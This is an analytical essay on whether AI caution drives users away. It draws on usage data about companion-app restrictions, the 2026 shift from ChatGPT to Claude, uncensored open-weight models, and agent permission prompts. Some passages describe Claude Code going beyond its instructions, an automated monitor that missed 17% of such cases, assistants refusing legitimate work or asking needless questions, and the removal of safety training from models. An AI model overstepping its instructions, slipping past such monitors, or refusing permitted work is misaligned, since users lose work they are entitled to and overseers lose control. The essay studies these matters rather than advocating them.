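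The size of the effect is less certain. Shah dates the update to mid-February, while De Freitas and colleagues date the first change to 3 February, so her figures may omit people who left immediately. But Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika on 3 February to stop processing Italians' data, and the app strengthened its age checks, so some of the lost users may have been unable to continue. Downloads also depend on advertising, and Replika had briefly run ads promoting suggestive pictures. The revenue figure may understate the loss, because someone who bought a year's subscription in January and quit in February wouldn't show up as lost revenue until the next renewal.

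It is also unclear how much of the anger was about strictness. De Freitas and colleagues argue that users felt they had lost a particular companion. They read 100 posts that software had classified as sad, and 40 linked the sadness to the total loss of the user's Replika. If they are right, making a companion colder or more forgetful could have caused a similar reaction without any new content rule.

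Later events at ChatGPT support this explanation. In 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users were fond of, with GPT-5. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises further research by De Freitas and colleagues on both events, covering 54,861 posts. According to that summary, users reacted to each with more negative posts, more talk of loss and more requests to restore what had been removed. Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found that people objected to losing a tool they worked with or a companion they were attached to. Having no choice made the protest considerably stronger.

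Some users of companion apps look for looser rules. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, found that posts about filters often asked for or recommended other services, mostly because those services allowed more erotic content. But a strict service could also grow quickly. Tong reports that Character.AI had recently removed pornographic content, although the company said it had never supported any. The service received 65 million visits in January 2023, up from fewer than 10,000 several months earlier. Its largest source of referrals was a website for a sexual fetish, so some visitors may have hoped to get around the rules.

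### Character.AI's limits on minors, 2025

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It was facing pressure from lawmakers and lawsuits that blamed its characters for harm to children (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*, 2025). Unlike in the earlier cases, the company excluded a group of users, so those under 18 who stopped chatting after the ban had not necessarily chosen to leave.

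Character.AI had grown to more than 20 million users before the ban on minors, according to Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?* (2026). It had 12 million when the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość* (2026). If both figures count users in the same way, the audience shrank by at least 40%. The ban explains part of the decline. If a tenth of the original users were minors, it would have removed 2 million of the 8 million users lost. Dataconomy (2025) reports that under-18 use had already declined noticeably after earlier safety measures.

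Adults had reasons to leave Character.AI that were unrelated to the age limit. The company introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and it simplified some of its models to save money. Users noticed more ads, new usage limits and changes to the available models, according to Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment* (2026).

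Character.AI's revenue rose as its audience shrank, which suggests that safety rules alone did not bankrupt it, although *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's own statement, mentions "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Sacra, a research firm, estimated annualized revenue of $30 million in July 2025, or about $2.5 million a month. Court documents cited by Playtech put revenue at about $5.3 million in August 2026. Advertising provided much of the increase. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ad revenue grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month over 13 months.

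The main problem was the cost of running the service. Computing cost $56.1 million from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. That was about 58 cents a month for each of the 12 million users, compared with 44 cents of revenue. If the 8 million missing users had come back at the same average revenue and computing cost, the company would have lost about $1 million more each month. More users alone wouldn't have saved the company, although new users could have been cheaper or more profitable than average.

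Permissive rules also created some of the pressure on these companies. Italy acted against Replika because of reports that minors could reach sexual content, and the lawsuits against Character.AI concerned conversations it had allowed. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualized images of real people. Such blocks reduce use even among people who liked the looser rules, so a change in Grok's total use that month would not measure what users wanted.

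### The movement from ChatGPT to Claude in 2026

In late February 2026, some users moved towards Anthropic because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then reached its own deal with the Pentagon, which covered "all lawful uses", according to The News International's *ChatGPT or 'QuitGPT'?* (2026).

Kara Lee (2026) published Sensor Tower's estimates for the following days in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. The table shows day-to-day changes in US activity.

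| Measure | Date | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| App downloads | Friday 27 February | +37% | +14% |
| App downloads | Saturday 28 February | +51% | −13% |
| Daily app users | Saturday 28 February | +5% | −13% |
| Daily app users | Sunday 1 March | +8% | −5% |

Claude's downloads roughly doubled in two days, and it became the top app in Apple's US store on 28 February. Its in-app subscription revenue also rose by 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday, so some of the new users were willing to pay. *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts* (Singh, 2026) reports that Appfigures, a competitor of Sensor Tower, estimated a larger rise in downloads on Saturday, of 88%. Appfigures also found that Claude passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads that day, while Sensor Tower dated this to 2 March.

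Many headlines reported that ChatGPT uninstalls had risen by 295% on Saturday. That figure compares uninstalls with the day before and doesn't show the share of users who left. If one user in 1,000 had uninstalled the app on Friday, about four in 1,000 would have done so on Saturday. Lee also reports that ChatGPT's daily US users were only 2% below the previous week. That is probably a better guide than Saturday's 13% drop, because many people use ChatGPT for work or school and would use it less at the weekend anyway.

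Claude's gains were small compared to ChatGPT's size. Claude's daily US users grew by about 27% from Thursday to Sunday, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If the ratio was similar in the United States, Claude's new users equalled less than half a percent of ChatGPT's users there. Some of the new users probably kept both apps.

ChatGPT kept growing over the longer term, though the backlash may have slowed its growth. Tech.eu reported more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026.

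Claude had also been gaining before the dispute peaked. It ranked 124th in Apple's US store on 28 January and had climbed roughly 100 places by 22 February. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Newsmax's *Claude Tops ChatGPT in Apple App Store* (2026) said free users had grown by over 60% since the start of the year and paid subscribers had more than doubled. Both figures include the weeks before OpenAI's deal.

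Other events also encouraged people to leave ChatGPT for Claude. A boycott of ChatGPT called QuitGPT had started in early February, partly because OpenAI's president had donated to a political group supporting Donald Trump. Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing memories, which made it easier to switch to Claude. US downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also grew faster than usual. Some people who deleted ChatGPT were probably protesting against OpenAI or the government and would have accepted any convenient alternative.

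Anthropic's refusal also did not inconvenience most new users. They were not asking for help with surveillance or weapons, and a student who switched to Claude for essay feedback was no more likely to have a request refused because of the dispute. The episode shows that limits on customers and purposes can attract people, but not that people like being refused.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the Pentagon, whose requests Anthropic had refused, was preparing to move all its classified AI work elsewhere by October. The same policy therefore attracted people it did not restrict but lost the customer it did. A value-conservative AI could divide its users in a similar way. People concerned about inherited changes to grief might trust it more for withholding the gene therapy, while patients who wanted the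 therapy might go elsewhere.

### Does caution explain Anthropic's growth?

Anthropic reported that its revenue run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, grew from about $1 billion in early 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. This growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that a developer known for caution must lose to less careful rivals. But it is not evidence that caution helps unless customers chose Anthropic because of its caution.

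Consumers who admired the Pentagon refusal cannot explain most of the increase in revenue. At $20 a month, an extra $46 billion a year would require about 190 million subscribers. If ChatGPT had 1.2 billion mobile users and Claude had a sixtieth as many, Claude would have 20 million. This comparison is rough because it omits people who use Claude on a computer and those who pay for more expensive plans. But the gap is so large that most of the extra revenue almost certainly came from businesses and software developers.

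Some businesses may value caution. A bank might prefer a supplier with strict data rules and a predictable model, and Anthropic advertises its safeguards to companies. But the bank also wants the model to reliably do the work it has approved, and it would gain nothing if the model refused harmless questions about fraud. It might still choose a less cautious supplier if that supplier's model were much better.

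Coding ability probably explains more. Businesses pay for code that works, and programming rarely involves the content that assistants refuse, so a developer can use Claude all day without noticing how it handles questions about drugs or weapons. If these customers come for coding ability, they should move when a competitor releases a better coding model, whereas many should stay if they come for caution. Fradkin's evidence that users move quickly to new models fits the ability explanation better, although it does not isolate coding.

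General business demand for AI would also have raised Anthropic's revenue, even if its customers did not care about its rules. Researchers could try to separate the explanations by comparing developers' shares of business spending over time. If Anthropic's revenue grew at the same rate as other developers', its growth would be little evidence about the effect of caution. Even if its share rose, researchers would still need to compare customers who cared about its rules with customers who cared mainly about performance.

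Anthropic's growth is good evidence that some caution is compatible with commercial success, but weak evidence that caution causes it. Claude's caution is also fairly mild, since it still performs most of the tasks customers request. A system that abstained from every disputed decision could lose many more customers.

### Why companion apps lose more users

The contrast between Replika and ChatGPT suggests that a service loses more users when a restriction removes more of the product. Replika's weekly users fell by 26% after it removed erotic role-play, while ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 2% after a deal that left the product unchanged. The percentages measure different things, and the users were reacting to opposite kinds of change. But about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their character, according to De Freitas and colleagues, so the restriction affected the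 main reason many of them used the app.

Attachment can also make people stay with a companion they are unhappy with, because leaving would mean losing a character they have known for years. NovelAI reduced this loss by letting people load their old stories and continue with the same characters. One user in CoreWeave's case study described feeling reunited with a character from an earlier adventure. A rival to a companion app may therefore need to reproduce users' existing relationships as well as offer looser rules.

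Users of general assistants usually feel less of this attachment, although the campaign to keep GPT-4o shows that some do. The closest equivalent to Replika's change would be a general assistant that suddenly stopped writing code. Programmers would probably leave in large numbers, but people who used it to plan holidays might not notice.

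## Demand for open-weight models with safety training removed

A user tired of refusals can switch from a company's assistant to an open-weight model run at home. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people can disable a model's safety training once its parameters are public. The resulting uncensored models rarely refuse, so their popularity can look like a direct measure of how many people want a less cautious AI.

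### How many uncensored models exist

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. It also found 8,164 copies compressed to run on ordinary computers. An AI model sorted the entries and nobody checked its decisions by hand, so these counts are approximate.

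Two earlier studies used broader definitions. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories (model folders) on Hugging Face by searching for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay". The search for "roleplay" may have added some models that nobody had uncensored. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 models, but its list includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that had no safety training to remove.

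The supply of uncensored models is growing quickly. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original uncensored models per month before November 2025 and about 338 per month afterwards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The total number of models on the site only about doubled in 2025. Still, 6,000 models are less than 0.3% of the more than two million there.

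### Why supply is weak evidence of demand

Output of uncensored models jumped in November 2025 because new software automated the work of making them. The number of people making them rose from roughly 640 to 1,055 within a few months. Because the models had become much easier to make, output could have risen even if demand had not.

The earlier growth also depended heavily on the supply of new open models. Sokhansanj found that the number of uncensored models tended to jump after companies released major ones, and that growth slowed in 2025, when companies released fewer notable open models. This suggests that hobbyists alter whatever is new, although each new model also brings new refusals that users may want to remove.

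Some people publish these models out of conviction. The developer of one program for removing safety training told NPR that he objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. Someone with that motive might keep publishing even if hardly anyone downloaded the models.

The copies are even weaker evidence of demand, because three accounts made 52% of them. One of the three converts nearly everything it finds, and uncensored models are only 6% of its output. The largest account takes public requests, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. A request shows that somebody wanted a particular model, but it takes almost no effort to submit.

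Supply can also exceed use for open models whose safeguards have not been removed. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied companies that run open models for paying customers and found that a fair number offered QwQ-32B, but few customers used it.

Applications are better evidence of demand, because each one takes work to build. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. About 37% were general chatbots. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the new software increased the supply of models, so the larger supply can't have started it, but it coincided with improvements to a service that makes models easy to install. Most of the projects seem to have small audiences. GitHub users give stars to projects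 they like or want to find again, and these projects had about 11,600 stars in total, or about seven each.

### How often people download them

Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half of the models on its platform had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. theCUBE Research put the share of models below 200 downloads at 85.6% for August 2026. A thousand new uncensored models could therefore add very little use.

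Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models up to 9 September 2025, although he had no figures for about a tenth of the repositories. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model, had 38.4 million. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads of its open models in six months.

*Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) gives a site-wide total of 45.4 billion downloads up to 1 October 2025. Uncensored models would account for about 0.1% of these. That figure somewhat understates their popularity among comparable models, because most downloads are of small models for tasks such as classifying text or recognising images. Text-generating models made up only 9.5% of downloads from the 50 most popular publishers, or about 3.5 billion. Downloads of uncensored models are equal to about 1.2%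 of that smaller total.

The share depends heavily on which models count as uncensored. The models that Lin and colleagues found averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, which would be 5% of the same 3.5 billion. But Mistral-7B-v0.1 alone accounts for 20 million of those downloads. Even with this broad definition, people overwhelmingly download text-generating models that nobody has uncensored.

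Comparing downloads of uncensored and ordinary open models gives fairly direct evidence about demand for permissiveness, because both are equally free and private. The comparison may understate how many individuals choose uncensored models, since businesses and automated systems probably download the ordinary ones far more often.

The number of downloads also differs from the number of users. Some software downloads a model automatically every time its developers test a change, and according to AI World, people download the same model repeatedly, sometimes on purpose to make it look popular. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which gave 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025, about a twentieth of the raw total. Sokhansanj's 43.1 million is a raw count, so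 dividing it by the filtered 2.2 billion would be a mistake.

Download counts can overstate use, since someone who tries ten uncensored models in an evening and deletes them all adds at least ten downloads. They can also understate it, because a person may keep one model for years, and a company may download a model once and run it for thousands of customers.

Even if all 43.1 million downloads came from different people who had stopped using ChatGPT, the migration would equal less than 4% of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in 2026. The true share is probably much smaller, even allowing for growth in downloads since September 2025.

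### Permissiveness, price, privacy and control

Someone who runs an uncensored model at home pays no subscription, and no company can read the conversations or withdraw the model. Download counts don't distinguish a novelist who switches because an assistant refused to write a murder scene from one who switches because she doesn't want a company to store her unpublished manuscript.

In one survey, Grok's users ranked content policy first among their reasons. The motives of people who run models at home are harder to observe. NPR found users on X who said they used uncensored models to generate pornography, but such anecdotes can't show how common any motive is.

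Businesses have their own reasons to want control over the models they use. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) summarises a Mozilla report on open models. Mozilla's chief technology officer says a US export order on 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to stop offering Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. A company that moved to an open model after losing access that day may never have had a request refused.

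Users usually get a more capable model by staying with a commercial assistant. Leading open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, whose parameters are private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. But the models that people uncensor are mostly small enough to run at home. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, a leading open model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

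An 8-billion-parameter model is much less capable than a leading assistant, so anyone who switches to one must care a good deal about permissiveness, privacy or cost. The low download figures suggest that few people make this switch. More might if a much better uncensored model could run on a cheap laptop, so the low figures partly reflect how weak the alternatives are today.

The cleanest test would be to offer people the same model with and without its safety training, on the same website and at the same price. Any difference in use would then come mostly from the safety-trained model's refusals.

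### What the OpenRouter figures show

The largest recorded shift towards open models was on OpenRouter, the marketplace that Fradkin studied. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, which are words or parts of words that a model reads or writes.

Taboga (2026) reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that closed models processed about 80% of the tokens there in mid-2025. He says they cost around six times as much as open models, although his average prices, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, imply about eight times. By July 2026, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had only 23% of the traffic. These figures might be read as evidence for the competitiveness objection, if customers had abandoned cautious American models for more permissive ones.

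Taboga's estimates of weekly use show when this happened:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US companies (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The fall from 80% to 23% exaggerates the change, because the first figure covers all closed models and the second covers those of just four companies. The shift was still large. In Mozilla's report, which tracked open-weight models directly, their share rose from about a third in late 2025 to more than half by mid-2026.

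But very little of this traffic can have gone to uncensored models. Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter on 3 October 2025. The most used open models in June 2026 came from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Tencent and MiniMax. Major open model families typically come with safety training, and Chinese models also censor some subjects, as Taboga notes. A customer who moves from Claude to DeepSeek may therefore have fewer requests refused on some topics and more on others.

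Li and colleagues point out that companies hosting the same open model put different safety filters around it. Even a record of which model a customer chose would therefore not show how often the customer's requests were refused.

Price explains the shift away from cautious developers such as Anthropic better than demand for fewer restrictions does. Taboga cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. According to Mozilla, a division of Microsoft cancelled most of its licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after token charges exhausted its annual AI budget within months.

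Low prices also lead people to use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise give it. Suppose a company uses 10 million tokens a week from a closed model to draft contracts, then adds a cheap open model that uses 90 million tokens a week to sort old emails. The closed model's share of the company's tokens falls from 100% to 10%, although it still drafts every contract.

Something similar seems to have happened on OpenRouter. The four US companies' closed models processed almost forty times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January 2025, and nearly three times as many as in January 2026. They lost share because the rest of the market grew much faster. Some customers left, but the totals cannot show how many.

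Refusals also do not easily explain the timing. The four companies' share barely changed during 2025, then fell by 39 percentage points in six months. For refusals to be the cause, customers must have suddenly stopped tolerating them, or the closed models must have become much stricter. The arrival of new open models is a simpler explanation. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, processed more tokens than any other model in June 2026.

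OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data to measure the popularity of open models because it covers a limited selection of users and models. They also found that its figures favor models that developers can't easily get elsewhere. The data excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI and people who use the ChatGPT app.

Developers who adopt open models often keep using closed ones. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData of developers adding AI features to their applications, 79% used open models, 71% used closed models and 50% used both. Among teams using closed models, 63% had released a product, compared with 51% of teams using open ones. Developers who had given up on open models were more likely than those who kept them to complain about poor performance, difficult integration and maintenance.

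Refusals could still explain a small part of the shift. Taboga lists caution among many traits that might lead customers to prefer one model over another, and a company running a role-play app has reason to avoid a model that often refuses users' requests. If refusals mattered, open models should have gained more in fiction, role-play and security work than in translation or summarising, so traffic broken down by task would be much more informative than total traffic.

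### Professionals and paying customers

Professionals could matter more than an equal number of other users, because they pay for AI and lose working time when it refuses. For example, an assistant might refuse to help a security tester attack a client's network with the client's permission, or to tell a biologist how a virus infects cells.

Uncensored models have legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, said police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. But neither described a professional who had left a cautious assistant because it refused legitimate work.

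The applications that 10a Labs found suggest that security is a source of demand. They included 257 cybersecurity tools, compared with 92 projects for sexual role-play or stories. But some of the cybersecurity tools are for criminals. 10a Labs classified a quarter of all the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. A program that tests a network's defenses may look much like one that attacks it, so the number of tools doesn't show how many of their users are defenders.

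Security defenders also have a strong reason to keep using closed models. NPR reports that the most advanced ones, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, are becoming good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. A defender who switched to a weaker model might miss a flaw that an attacker then finds. It would make more sense to use a closed model for most of the work and an uncensored one for the steps the closed model refuses.

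Removing refusals may not be enough to get biologists useful answers. Some developers filter dangerous topics out of their training data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes as a more robust protection against misuse. A model that never learned the material will answer badly even if it no longer refuses. A biologist with a legitimate need might do better to ask a developer for special access to a stronger model.

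Novelists can probably switch more easily, since NovelAI's early subscribers were willing to pay for a weaker model. But a novelist could write most of a book with Claude and use another model for the two chapters Claude won't help with.

Paid services offer another way to measure demand for uncensored models, since paying shows more commitment than downloading a model for free. 10a Labs reports that one such service, Venice, commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of a popular family of them. Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its general uncensored model and $0.50 for one designed for role-play. The higher price suggests that Venice expects some customers to pay extra for role-play, although that model may also cost more to run.

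Even an exact count of Venice's customers would overstate the paying demand for permissiveness. Venice offers 144 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so some customers may never use an uncensored one. People have also republished the model it commissioned at least 73 times on Hugging Face, where anyone can download it for free, so customers who use that model through Venice are paying at least partly to avoid running it themselves. Venice's revenue from uncensored models alone would be a better measure, especially alongside a count of how many of those customers still subscribed to ChatGPT or Claude.

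## How much freedom users give AI agents

Asking before acting is the kind of caution most like a value-conservative AI's, and users of AI agents can choose how much their agents ask.

### What an approval prompt is

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, before most of these actions, it shows an approval prompt with the proposed command and waits for the user to allow or reject it. Someone who starts a long task and goes to lunch may return to find that the agent stopped after two minutes.

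Some approval prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

Users can turn off most permission prompts in seconds. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, they can change the agent's mode with a keyboard shortcut. One mode lets the agent edit files without asking, and in "auto mode" a second AI model checks the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to. "Bypass" mode allows almost everything, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. Users can also click "don't ask again", write a rule that always allows certain commands, or confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage.

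Bypass mode turns off approval prompts, but the agent can still ask its own questions. Approval prompts come from fixed rules and appear whether or not the agent is uncertain. The agent's own questions usually reflect uncertainty about what the user wants, so they are closer to what a value-conservative AI would ask. A user who turns off approval prompts has not, by doing so, rejected the agent's own questions.

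### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed figures. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. It also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

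The increase in automatic approval may partly reflect who kept using the product. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more freedom from the start. If people who preferred manual approval used Claude Code less, the share of automatic approval would rise even if nobody changed their habits.

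Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
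| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, while the agent was frequently asking users questions. An agent that asks often can therefore still gain users quickly, although the growth doesn't show that users liked being asked. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

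### Approval fatigue

People who see many similar prompts may stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because someone who read every prompt would also approve 97% if only 3% were bad.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

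The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files were at risk. Anthropic was also promoting auto mode when it published the results. But lower stakes don't easily explain why testers did worse as the session went on, and independent research suggests that many people pay little attention to prompts.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

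The same people still wanted limits. About 77% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated agent that sometimes did more than they had requested. Some could set rules in advance, and they set most of them to "ask". Yet according to Salerno and colleagues, people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far, which suggests that wanting to be asked doesn't mean people consider each request carefully.

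### Poorly aimed caution

If an agent asks for approval 60 times a day and the user spends 20 seconds on each request, approvals take 20 minutes a day. Asking only about the riskiest tenth of those actions would reduce that to 2 minutes.

If answering all 60 prompts prevents mistakes that would take an average of 5 minutes a day to repair, the user loses 15 minutes a day overall and would sensibly switch the prompts off. But if the six riskiest actions account for 4 of those 5 minutes, prompting only for those six saves the user 2 minutes a day overall and is worth keeping. Someone who disables all 60 prompts may therefore be rejecting badly chosen questions rather than caution.

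Developers have already made cuts of roughly this size. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%, which would leave about 10 of the 60. OpenAI went further with Codex, its programming agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Codex's internal use with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox. The other 720 would previously have interrupted someone. A second AI agent approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three.

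Asking users for permission less often is an improvement only if the automated check catches the right actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly counted the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A value-conservative AI would have the same difficulty deciding what people have endorsed.

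People also need to understand the few approval prompts that remain. Testers missed most dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. By contrast, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is unsafe, but they don't approve everything automatically.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested better-designed permission prompts with 16 people. Before the test, 13 of them said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Participants granted limited permissions 13.3% of the time with ordinary prompts and 46.3% of the time with prompts that offered suitable limits. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that some people who grant unlimited access would accept a restriction if it were easy to choose.

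### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is the clearest example of enthusiasm for a loosely controlled agent. It is a personal assistant that runs on the user's device, takes instructions through messaging apps, and can browse the web, run commands and edit files. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* calls it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history and reports that it had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, or copies of its code, by 26 August 2026.

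OpenClaw's lack of restrictions was part of its appeal. Two security experts told Fortune (2026) that people were excited because they could customize it however they wanted. The same article warned that OpenClaw could leak data, run unintended commands or obey malicious instructions hidden in material it read. Adversa AI, a security company that stands to benefit from such warnings, reported that within two months OpenClaw had a critical flaw that let attackers run their own code. The company also counted more than 800 malicious add-ons and tens of thousands of exposed installations.

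Some institutions tried to limit the use of OpenClaw. TechRadar reported that Microsoft warned against running it on personal or work devices. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese authorities had barred state-run enterprises from using it, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenClaw Frenzy Turns China Into Agentic AI’s Biggest Test Bed* describes a government warning against installing it on office computers. infosecge's *China Restricted OpenClaw at Banks and Government Agencies* says the restrictions followed two official security warnings on 10 and 11 March and were not a complete ban. Meanwhile, technology hubs in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidizing companies that built on OpenClaw.

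OpenClaw's popularity on GitHub shows that many people are interested in a powerful agent despite serious warnings. But stars don't measure use, and they can't show whether anyone abandoned a more cautious agent. Users may have accepted OpenClaw's weak controls because few other products let them handle their email from a messaging app. A better test would offer OpenClaw with and without confirmation prompts before risky actions and compare how many people kept using each version.

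### Trust, tedium or competition

Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as users' trust building steadily. Other evidence supports this. Among Anthropic's employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% were more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker. If trust explains the rise, users are giving an agent more freedom because it is reliable, and a cautious agent could earn the same freedom.

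Tedium explains some behavior that trust doesn't. The testers stopped catching dangerous commands within a single session, which gave them little time to learn whether the agent was reliable. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything an agent could do. Someone who trusted the agent with particular tasks would be more likely to write narrower rules. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, and the researchers say these users accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

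If users chose bypass mode mainly because they dislike tedium, they should accept an automated check that rarely interrupts them, but if they object to caution itself, they should keep bypassing the check. By April 2026, most of OpenAI's internal use of Codex in its desktop app came from the automated review mode, which seems to support the tedium explanation. But a configuration that OpenAI describes for its own staff requires Codex to stay in a sandbox, so employees may not have been free to choose full access.

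The third explanation is that users give agents freedom because cautious developers or employers fall behind. Anthropic says that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. Some of that difference may be because more productive teams adopted auto mode first. But if part of it comes from fewer interruptions, a company that insists on approving every action is at a disadvantage.

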